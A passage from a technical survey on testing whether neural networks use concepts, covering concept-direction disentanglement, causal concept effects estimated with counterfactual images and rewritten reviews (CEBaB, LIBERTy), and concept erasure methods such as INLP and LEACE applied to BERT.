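Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network unchanged and push the directions apart. They train the directions for many concepts together and add a penalty to the loss of the pattern method:

$$L = L_{\text{pattern}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert^2.$$

The rows of $C$ are the directions, rescaled to length 1, and the penalty is zero when all of them are perpendicular. The main dataset consists of celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties both occur mostly on men. Adding the ordinary "necktie" direction to the activations of an image generator also produced moustaches and glasses. Adding the perpendicular version produced a necktie and left the face largely unchanged.

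In another test, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair after adding timestamps to 40 per cent of the blond images and 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with timestamps and a tenth of those without. Suppressing the ordinary timestamp direction made the network slightly more accurate on images with timestamps but much less accurate on clean images. Suppressing the perpendicular direction gave good accuracy on both.

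Moderate values of $\alpha$ made the directions perpendicular without reducing how well they separated the examples on average, although some concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect. Very large values made the directions much worse at separating the examples.

Making two concept directions perpendicular can make them less accurate. Suppose stripes shift the activations by $(1, 0)$ and grass by $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the two concepts are uncorrelated in every dataset. If the output is $a_2$, stripes have no effect on it. Turning both directions outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular changes the stripes direction to about $(0.95, -0.32)$. The measured sensitivity to stripes is then about −0.32 for every photograph, although the true value is 0.

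*From Stories to Features* (2026) found such an overlap when comparing directions for 1,036 concepts in the language model Qwen3-8B. The direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, compared with a median of 0.163 over all the other concepts. Repeated estimates were precise enough to tell the two directions apart. Because warmth and empathy are related in meaning, forcing their directions to be perpendicular could remove part of what each represents.

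Joint regression deals with correlated labels without requiring perpendicular directions. As *ICON decomposition* points out, methods that analyse one concept at a time cannot separate its contribution from those of correlated concepts. Zhou and Gerych instead predict the activations from all the concept labels together. With labels $s$ for stripes and $g$ for grass, the model is

$$a = m + s\,\beta_s + g\,\beta_g + \text{error}.$$

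The vector $\beta_s$ estimates how the activations differ between striped and plain photographs with the same grass label. With enough data, it is $(1, 0)$ in both examples with grass.

Zhou and Gerych tested this with 256 concepts in photographs of objects. Replacing differences of means with joint regression reduced the overlap between directions (the root mean square of their cosine similarities) from 0.171 to 0.111. Training additional layers on top of the original model reduced it further, to 0.057, but changed the representation. The final directions also detected their concepts less accurately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.868, compared with 0.907 for the differences of means.

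The regression controls only for concepts that have labels, and Zhou and Gerych state that it does not isolate a perfect causal effect. It also cannot separate the effects of concepts that always occur together. For example, in the third version of Elements, the labels for "red" and "triangle" would be identical if each example showed a single object. Zhou and Gerych add an L2 penalty to stabilise the regression, but in this case the penalty would split the combined effect equally between the two concepts.

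### Why a clean direction does not show use

Joint regression finds a direction from activations and concept labels, without using the later layers. So in the first grass example, it gives the same clean stripes direction, $(1, 0)$, whether the network's output is $a_1$ or $a_2$, even though only a network with the output $a_1$ uses stripes.

Conceptual sensitivity along the clean direction would distinguish these two cases. But it would still have the limits of a derivative at one layer, and stripes in a real photograph may also affect the output through other directions.

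### When the concept is part of the class

The definition of use concerns what happens when the concept changes and everything else stays fixed. Nicolson and colleagues give blue and the sky as an example of concepts too closely linked to treat as independent. Naowarat and colleagues note that no subspace can separate two concepts that are themselves fundamentally entangled.

A concept can help define a class without causing this problem. Stripes help define the class of striped triangles, but in the first version of Elements an analyst can replace them with spots and keep the colour and shape. The correct label changes, and the analyst can check whether the network's output changes with it. The analyst has to specify the replacement, since a triangle without stripes must have some other texture. Replacing stripes with spots may have a different effect from replacing them with a solid colour.

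Zebras are harder because it is unclear what should stay fixed when the stripes are removed. An animal with a zebra's outline and a plain brown coat could count as an unusual zebra or as something close to a horse. If the animal must remain a typical zebra, the stripes cannot be removed. If only the outline, pose and background must stay the same, the edit is possible, but the training data may contain no such animal. The analyst then learns how the network responds to an unfamiliar image, which may differ from how it distinguishes ordinary zebras from horses.

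Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili instead ask whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the network's label, which can be tested without making the edit. An analyst can check whether every image labelled "zebra" contains stripes, and whether every striped image receives that label. If some plain animals are also labelled "zebra", stripes are not necessary. Even if all the labelled images contain stripes, the network might be responding only to the outline.

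## Changing the concept in the input and measuring the effect

An analyst can compare inputs with their counterfactuals without a concept direction or access to the activations. The hard part is making the counterfactuals. For a photograph of a zebra, for example, the analyst has to create a second version in which only the stripes are missing.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable gets its value. Let $C_0$ be the concept of interest, with a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $C_1, \dots, C_k$ be the other concepts. Then

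$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = q(\epsilon_C), \qquad x = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_x).$$

The function $q$ determines which concepts occur together, and $g$ turns them into an image $x$. The noise terms $\epsilon_C$ and $\epsilon_x$ stand for everything else that varies. An intervention overwrites $C_0$ after $q$ runs but before $g$ runs, so the other concepts keep their values.

Let $F(x)$ be the network's output for the class in question. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is

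$$\text{CaCE} = E[F(x) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - E[F(x) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

If the output is a probability, the CaCE lies between −1 and 1. A value of 0.3 for stripes and "zebra" means that stripes raise the probability of "zebra" by 30 percentage points on average.

Without an intervention, an analyst can only compare images that happen to have the concept with images that do not:

$$E[F(x) \mid C_0 = 1] - E[F(x) \mid C_0 = 0].$$

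The two groups may also differ in other concepts. For example, suppose each image shows one bar, and a classifier outputs 0.9 for horizontal bars and 0.1 for vertical ones, whatever their colour. If 90 per cent of the red bars but only 10 per cent of the green bars are horizontal, the average outputs are

$$\text{red: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82, \qquad \text{green: } 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

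The conditional difference is 0.64. But repainting a bar never changes the output, so the CaCE of colour is 0.

A network can use a concept even when the concept's CaCE is 0. If stripes raised the zebra score by 0.4 on grass and lowered it by 0.4 on sand, and half of the photographs showed grass and half showed sand, the average would be 0. The analyst would have to look at the effect for each photograph to see that stripes changed the score.

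The CaCE also depends on $g$, the process that makes the images. Pasting a cut-out car into a street scene leaves out the shadow that the car would cast in a real photograph, so the same network may respond differently to the two images.

### Images in which the true effect is known

Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They could redraw any bar in the other colour and so calculate the CaCE of colour exactly. In one training set, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red. The network still learned to ignore colour and had a CaCE of 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They suggest that the correlation between colour and class made the TCAV score misleading. As in the earlier example with stripes and grass, the "red" direction may partly represent "horizontal".

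They then varied the strength of the correlation and built a second set of images by pasting an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They could calculate the true effect for these images by leaving the object out. In the table, the concept is "red" for the bars and the pasted object for the rooms.

| Images | Concept present in horizontal bars or bathrooms (%) | Concept present in vertical bars or showers (%) | CaCE | Conditional difference | TCAV score |
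|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60 | 40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 95 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The networks used colour when the correlation was strong enough. The conditional difference was too high in every row, and for the bars it shows little about the network. If both classes were equally large, a perfect classifier that responded only to orientation would have conditional differences of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 on the four sets of bars. The measured values are close to these, even though three of the four networks relied considerably on colour.

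A TCAV score is a share of inputs and the CaCE is the size of an effect, so the gap between a score of 0.76 and an effect of 0.00 does not measure TCAV's error. It is fairer to check whether TCAV ranks the networks correctly. Within each half of the table, a higher CaCE never goes with a lower TCAV score. But the conditional difference also ranks the networks correctly, because the networks relied more on the concept when it was a better guide to the class. TCAV misranked the network trained on the 90–10 bars, which ignored colour but had a score of 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of two networks that used colour.

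Networks did not always use a concept that was correlated with the class in the training data. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When they used classes that were easier to tell apart, the networks did not use the pasted object, and its CaCE was 0.

The third dataset consisted of handwritten digits, each with its own typical colour. The effect here is the average absolute change across the ten class probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.2 because a complete switch from one digit to another changes only two of them. Changing the colour had an effect of 0.094, nearly half the maximum, when the colours varied little around the typical one, and 0.058 when they varied more. The conditional differences were 0.154 and 0.118 respectively. A deep network also tended to rely on colour more than a simple one trained on the same digits.

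### Making counterfactual images with a generator

Ordinary photographs are harder to redraw than coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues train a second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to approximate $g$. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, $z$, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from $z$. Both parts also receive the image's class label and concept label. Because the decoder receives the concept label separately, $z$ does not have to contain that information and can ideally describe everything else. To make a counterfactual image, the analyst keeps $z$ and the class label but gives the decoder the opposite concept label.

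There are two ways to estimate the CaCE from this. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder, $G$. It draws $z$ at random, generates one image with the concept and one without, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many draws:

$$F(G(z, 1)) - F(G(z, 0)).$$

EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image $x$. The encoder finds a suitable $z$, and the decoder generates the version with the opposite concept label. For an image that has the concept, the estimated effect is

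$$F(x) - F(G(z, 0)).$$

This second method can explain the classifier's output for a single photograph or a chosen set, such as the images it misclassifies. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, using a sample in which 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men wore glasses. The network gave one photograph of a person with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman". The probability was 0.40 for a generated version without glasses, so the estimated effect was 0.48.

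The next table compares the two estimates with a reference value. For bars and rooms, the reference is the true CaCE. For faces, the concept is blond hair, the two classes are women and men, and the reference comes from another image generator, StarGAN.

| Images | Concept present in each class (%) | Reference | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60 and 40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
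| Bars | 99 and 50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bars | 99 and 1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rooms | 60 and 40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99 and 50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Rooms | 99 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Faces | 60 and 40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Faces | 99 and 50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Faces | 99 and 1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Dec-CaCE was close to the true effect for bars and rooms, while EncDec-CaCE was often far too low, possibly because the encoder stores some of the concept in $z$, so changing the label only partly changes the image. EncDec-CaCE also compares a real image with a generated one, so any flaw in the generated image counts towards the effect. Dec-CaCE compares two generated images, which probably share many flaws.

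For faces, EncDec-CaCE matches the reference better, but this is weaker evidence. Goyal and colleagues calculated the reference in the same way, by comparing real photographs with StarGAN's versions of them, and two generators can make the same mistakes.

### How a generator inherits confounding

A generator learns from images in which concepts occur together, so it may change several when asked to change one. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds cars when asked for bicycles. Suppose grass in a photograph raises a network's zebra score by 0.4, and stripes have no effect. If the generator also removes the grass from half of the photographs when it removes the stripes, the estimated effect of stripes is 0.2.

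Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. In the first, the analyst treats the class label as the concept. Changing a "3" into a "7" should have a large effect on a good digit classifier, and a small estimate would suggest that the generator is too weak. In the second, the analyst adds a meaningless label to a random half of the images, which should have an effect close to zero. For coloured digits, the first check gave an effect of 0.152, against a maximum of 0.2, and the second gave 0.003.

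An estimate that passes both checks can still be wrong, though failing either one suggests it is badly wrong. Neither check addresses the problem in the grass example. The meaningless label is random, so it does not correlate with anything the generator could change by mistake.

Most current image editors are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. They can often follow written instructions, and they produce more realistic pictures than the autoencoder. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that instructs an editor to change one aspect of an image, then checks how the edit changes the classifier's confidence.

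An edited picture can look realistic and still contain unwanted changes, so researchers now check the edits separately from realism. The usual criteria are effectiveness (whether the concept changed) and minimality (whether the rest stayed the same). *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used a diffusion editor to change the apparent sex of people in photographs. Human annotators checked whether the apparent sex had changed and whether other attributes, such as blond or grey hair, had stayed the same. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a vision-language model a checklist of the concepts that the edited image should contain. Human and automatic checks both miss changes to anything that isn't on their lists.

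Some generators preserve correlations between features on purpose. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, built a diffusion model in which users can switch concepts on and off. The model changes the relevant parts of the image as little as possible while "respecting feature correlations". This helps keep a face plausible, but it makes the result harder to interpret as the effect of one concept, because correlated features may change too.

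### Direct and total effects

Whether an edit changes too much also depends on which effect is being measured. If age causes grey hair, an edit that makes someone look older should perhaps also turn their hair grey. The total effect of age includes the effect of grey hair, whereas the direct effect does not. The definition of use holds everything else fixed, so it refers to the direct effect. If a network responds only to grey hair, age has a nonzero total effect on its output, even though the network does not use other signs of age.

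To measure a concept's total effect, researchers need a causal model that specifies which concepts affect which others. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds one to a text-to-image diffusion model. When it changes a person's age or sex in a brain scan, the sizes of the brain and its fluid-filled ventricles change too, as the assumed causal model requires.

Bjøru and colleagues also combine a causal model of the concepts with an image generator, but report the probability of sufficiency instead of an average change. For stripes and "zebra", this is the probability that adding stripes to a photograph that has none and is not labeled "zebra" would change its label to "zebra". If adding stripes changed the label to "zebra" for 20 of 100 such photographs, the probability would be 0.2. The result depends on the assumed causal model, and they stress that readers must interpret it under the same assumptions.

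### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

People can edit text without special software, which makes it possible to collect thousands of counterfactual inputs. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. For example, a worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one, or remove the waiter altogether. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the original reviews. Five people labelled each text as positive, negative or unclear on each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars.

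For a review $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the individual causal concept effect is the difference in the network's output:

$$\text{ICaCE}(x, x') = F(x') - F(x).$$

Here $F$ is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect is a list too. Abraham and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict the star rating. They then compared the change in its predicted rating with the change in the human ratings when an aspect went from negative to positive.

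| Aspect | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT used all four aspects, and food had the largest effect on both BERT and people. But service and ambiance affected BERT more than they affected people.

Abraham and colleagues use these effects to grade other explanation methods. Each method predicts the effect of an edit without access to the edited text, and the prediction is then compared with the measured effect. The direction error is the cosine distance between the predicted and measured effects, treated as vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The size error is the difference between the vectors' lengths.

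| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | Finds another real review with the desired aspect labels and compares the outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Conditional difference | Compares average outputs for reviews with each label | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from all four aspect labels, then changes one label | 0.63 | 0.54 |
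| TCAV | Calculates the sensitivity of each star rating along a concept direction | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model to ignore the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | Erases the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The simple matching method had the lowest size error and nearly the lowest direction error, although it does not use the network's internals. TCAV was no better than random at predicting the direction of an effect and worse than random at predicting its size.

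Part of TCAV's poor result comes from the way the test uses it. Abraham and colleagues needed a prediction for each review, so they replaced the share of positive sensitivities with the sensitivities themselves. They gave matching and the S-Learner information about whether the edit made the aspect better or worse, but did not give it to TCAV. A method that predicts the same list for an edit and its reverse has an average direction error of exactly 1, because the true effects are opposites. INLP also lacked this information, and it had the lowest direction error of all the methods. TCAV's size error is unsurprising too, since a slope for a tiny step need not match the effect of rewriting a sentence. The result still shows that these sensitivities cannot stand in for the effect of an edit.

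The human edits are imperfect too. For 99 per cent of them, a majority of annotators agreed that the edit had achieved its goal for the chosen aspect, but some edits also changed other things. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon" became "We loved our afternoon". This is labelled in the dataset as a change in ambiance from negative to unclear, although it reverses the whole review, and the rating rose from one star to five. In another case, a worker who had to add noise replaced the remark that this was a hotel restaurant with one that it was extremely loud.

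Two people may also make the same change differently. For 176 edits, the dataset includes a second version that another worker wrote with the same goal. Human ratings of the two versions usually differed by at most one star. A one-star difference is modest relative to the effect of changing the food, but larger than the average effect of changing the restaurant's noise level.

### Counterfactual texts written by language models

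In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues asked ChatGPT, instead of crowdworkers, to change one aspect of a review while keeping fixed any concepts that might confound the comparison. They used the difference in the network's output as the predicted effect. On the CEBaB reviews, the average error across five networks was 0.30 when the prompt included examples, compared with 0.58 for the matching method from the previous table and 0.52 for a matching method they developed.

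Gat and colleagues also proposed a less demanding standard for explanations, order-faithfulness. A method meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. For example, an auditor of a hiring model may need to know whether gender matters more than experience, even if the exact sizes of the effects are unknown. Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, but the proof assumes that they give the same average prediction as true counterfactuals, which a language model's edits may not do.

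Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite ranking in *LIBERTy*. They objected that CEBaB measures how well a method imitates human editors, which language models do well with short reviews. They instead generate the original texts from a causal model too, so they know what each counterfactual should contain. Their three datasets are interviews with nurses about their work, medical forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

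In the interviews, for example, the nurse's department depends on gender $G$ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), a number $R$ for race, and a noise term $\epsilon$:

$$\text{department} = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \epsilon).$$

The result is limited to values from 0 to 3. For example, a male nurse with $R = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.7$ has a sum of 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. To find the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep $\epsilon$ at 0.7 and set $G$ to 0. The sum falls to 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care instead.

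GPT-4o writes both interviews from these values, using the same outline and the same invented personal details each time. It always chooses the most likely next word, because random choices could produce two entirely different stories. Annotators gave the pairs an average plausibility score of 4.4 out of 5. They found 94 per cent of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85 per cent in the job applications.

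The table shows results averaged over five networks and three datasets. The error combines direction and size, and the order score is the share of pairs of effects that the method ranks correctly.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on activations of a network trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

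Rewriting, which had been the best method on CEBaB, now did worse than simple matching. Its order score was 0.49, about what guessing would achieve. Toker and colleagues explain that the rewriting model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, has no access to the equations behind the data, so it cannot determine that this nurse should move to intensive care.

A smaller test by Toker and colleagues, which compared several prompts on job applications, complicates this explanation. A prompt that told Gemini to keep every other concept fixed had an error of 0.54, slightly lower than the 0.57 of a prompt that allowed related concepts to change. If failing to change related concepts were the main problem, the first prompt should have done worse. The matching methods may have had a different advantage because they chose from texts that GPT-4o had written in the same way as the correct answers, while the rewritten texts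 came from another model with a different style.

The benchmark also measures total effects. If the network responds to the nurse's department and ignores gender, changing the gender can still change the output by changing the department. A method that correctly reported no direct use of gender would lose points. The methods could therefore rank differently on a test of whether the network uses gender itself.

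Toker and colleagues also used the paired texts to compare networks. When they changed the age of a nurse, GPT-4o's prediction of workplace violence changed by 0.30, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its class probabilities. In the causal model, the true risk changed by 1.15. The prediction of a small Qwen model trained on the data changed by 1.05. The researchers suspect that safety training made GPT-4o less responsive to demographic information. But GPT-4o was also not trained on these interviews, so it could not have learned the invented relationship between age and violence from them.

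### What the edit really changes

Some edits only approximate a change in the intended concept. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* notes that changing a person's sex without changing their identity or any unrelated attribute is impossible in practice. The edit can change the beard or hairline instead, and the experiment then measures the effect of those features. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) warns against treating edited medical scans as causal counterfactuals. Drawing fluid around the lungs in an X-ray does not show what the X-ray would look like if the patient had the disease, because the disease might also change other parts of the image.

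This matters less when the question is only about the network. If an auditor wants to know whether a classifier responds to visible fluid, an edit that adds only the fluid is the right test, even if no patient would ever have such a scan. However, the classifier may respond differently to unrealistic images than to real ones.

Edits can also leave traces. Removing an object from a photograph may leave a smooth patch, and the network might respond to the patch. One remedy is to make a control edit with the same tool and subtract its effect. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, used this idea to measure how much vision-language models rely on the surrounding scene when they answer questions such as "is there a fork?". They erased an object but left the things that usually occur with it, then asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated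 absent object in the same edited image. Reliance on the scene is the difference between the two error rates:

$$P(\text{wrong about the erased object}) - P(\text{wrong about the unrelated object}).$$

A smooth patch appears in both cases, so much of its effect should cancel out. A leftover shadow of the erased object would not cancel, because it would skew only the model's answers about that object. Mohammad and Younis also tried placebo edits on two models. These edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

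They tested the effect of misleading text in a similar way, by pasting the name of an absent object into a photograph. As a control, they pasted in the name of the object that was there. Across nine models not used to design the measure, reliance on the pasted words had a rank correlation of 0.93 with errors on unedited photographs of real objects with misleading handwritten stickers. This is good evidence that the models were responding to the words and not to the editing.

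Even a perfect edit does not show where in the network the concept has its effect. Two networks that give the same output for every photograph have the same CaCE for stripes, even if one represents stripes along a single direction and the other represents them across many.

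## Removing the concept from the activations

An analyst can also erase the concept from the activations of one layer instead of editing the input. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a test of whether a network uses the concept. A network that uses it for a task should do worse without it. If performance hardly changes, the concept probably contributes little at that layer. The paper tested whether BERT relies on grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, to predict words. These properties are hard to study by editing text because nobody can rewrite a sentence so that its words have no part of speech.

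### Repeated projection

Elazar and colleagues erased each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The analyst trains a linear probe with weight vector $w$, then removes the component along $w$ from every activation vector:

$$\tilde a = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

The probe now gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still predict the property from another direction, so the analyst trains one on the changed activations, removes its direction too, and repeats. The analyst stops when a new probe is no more accurate than always guessing the most common value (to within one percentage point, in this study). For a property with many possible values, the probe has one weight vector per value, and each round removes the directions of all these vectors.

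In the earlier example with two correlated activations, stripes shifted the activations by $(1, 0)$, the filter direction was $(1, -0.8)$, and the output was $a_2$. The first round projects out the filter and leaves only the direction $(0.8, 1)$. Striped and plain photographs differ along it on average, so a second probe would still be right about 59 per cent of the time. A second round removes that direction too, which makes the output the same for every photograph, even though the output never depended on stripes.

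Elazar and colleagues used two controls to detect this kind of damage. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this harms performance as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property. The second appends a vector for the correct label to the activations after erasure and retrains the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the harm.

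### What BERT lost

The table shows results for BERT's last layer. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common value (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's grammatical role) | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
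| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy, but erasing the phrase-boundary information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 4 points.

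The errors also match the erased property, as Harding's use criterion requires. When BERT filled in hidden words, erasing the coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the erasure and 3,982 after it.

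The result for phrase boundaries covers only the last layer, just before the prediction, and BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. With hidden words, erasing phrase ends at the last layer reduced accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and the middle layers were the most sensitive.

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.09 with the harm that erasure caused. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, since with six properties, only a very strong correlation would be detectable. The harm also depends on how many directions the method removes, which ranged from 22 to 738.

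The result for dependency labels is the least convincing. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves little for any task, and removing that many at random cut accuracy to 12.3 per cent. Giving the correct labels back after the targeted removal raised accuracy only to 73.8 per cent. Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels matter for word prediction, but acknowledged that the erasure had also removed unrelated features.

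### Erasing with the smallest change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to erase a concept without repeated rounds. They proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the mean activations are the same for every value of the concept. Equal means are enough because a linear probe's average output over a group of examples that share a value equals its output at the group's mean. For cross-entropy and other convex losses, the probe's average loss over the group therefore cannot be lower than its loss at that mean. If all the groups have the same mean, the probe gives the same output at each group's mean, so it cannot do better than a constant guess.

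Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the result simplifies to

$$\tilde a = a - \frac{w \cdot (a - \mu)}{w \cdot d}\, d, \qquad w = \Sigma_a^{-1} d,$$

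where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $d$ the pattern direction and $\Sigma_a$ the covariance matrix of all the activations. The filter $w$ measures how much of the concept is present, and the edit subtracts that amount of the pattern.

In the stripes example, LEACE changes $a_1$ by $-\big[(a_1 - \mu_1) - 0.8(a_2 - \mu_2)\big]$ and leaves $a_2$ alone. The output is $a_2$, so it stays the same, as it should for a network that does not use stripes. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the whole component along $d$. It also leaves the output unchanged here, but its average squared change to the activations is 1.25, compared with 0.61 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods coincide when the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

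*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table gives word prediction accuracy, which again started at 94.1 per cent.

| Property | INLP (%) | Random, same number of directions as INLP (%) | LEACE (%) | Random, same number of directions as LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
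| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, erasing the property with INLP did less harm than removing random directions, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses them. For the fine part of speech, this reverses the original result, because INLP happened to need 180 more directions in the repeat. LEACE removed at most 45 directions for any property and did more harm than random removal in every case. But the coarse part of speech appeared less important with LEACE, since erasing it caused a loss of 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

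The random control is still too weak because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. In the version with hidden words, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals after LEACE erased dependency labels, compared with 0.97 after random removal. Some of the extra harm may come simply from changing the activations more.

### Features that go with the concept

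*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that erasing a concept can also remove features the network needs for its task. This can happen even when the concept and the task have separate activations and the concept's own activations are enough for perfect accuracy. A probe that maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples, will still put some weight on the task's activations if they are correlated with the concept among those examples, because tilting the boundary this way increases the margin.

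For example, suppose the first activation records an animal's outline and the second its stripes, and a classifier answers "zebra" if the first is positive. If the stripes probe has the tilted direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, projecting it out has these effects on two photographs with the same outline:

$$(1, 2) \rightarrow (-0.32,\ 0.24), \qquad (1, -2) \rightarrow (1.6,\ -1.2).$$

The classifier's answer changes for the first photograph but not for the second. A classifier that ignored stripes now depends on them.

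Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". They then ran INLP on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated. At every level of correlation they tried, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. An analyst who took this drop as evidence that the classifier used negation would have been wrong. Comparing the drop with the effect of removing random directions would probably not have exposed the mistake, because random directions seldom coincide with the features a task needs.

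Stopping the erasure early does not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier detected number words, and the concept to be erased was sentence length. When the two were moderately correlated in the data, changing the length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to fall, more than it had before the erasure.

LEACE avoids the problem of tilted probe directions, but correlations between concepts still affect it. In the earlier grass example, the output was $a_2$, which recorded grass, and the pattern direction for stripes was $(1, 0.8)$ because most striped animals stood on grass. Any edit that hides stripes from every linear probe must make the average of $a_2$ the same for striped and plain animals. Such an edit therefore changes the network's output, even though the network uses only grass.

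An analyst can reduce this problem by fitting the eraser to examples in which the two concepts are independent. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes another option, SPLINCE, which prevents linear probes from detecting the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any eraser on a classifier known not to use the concept. An eraser that makes that classifier depend on the concept is unsuitable.

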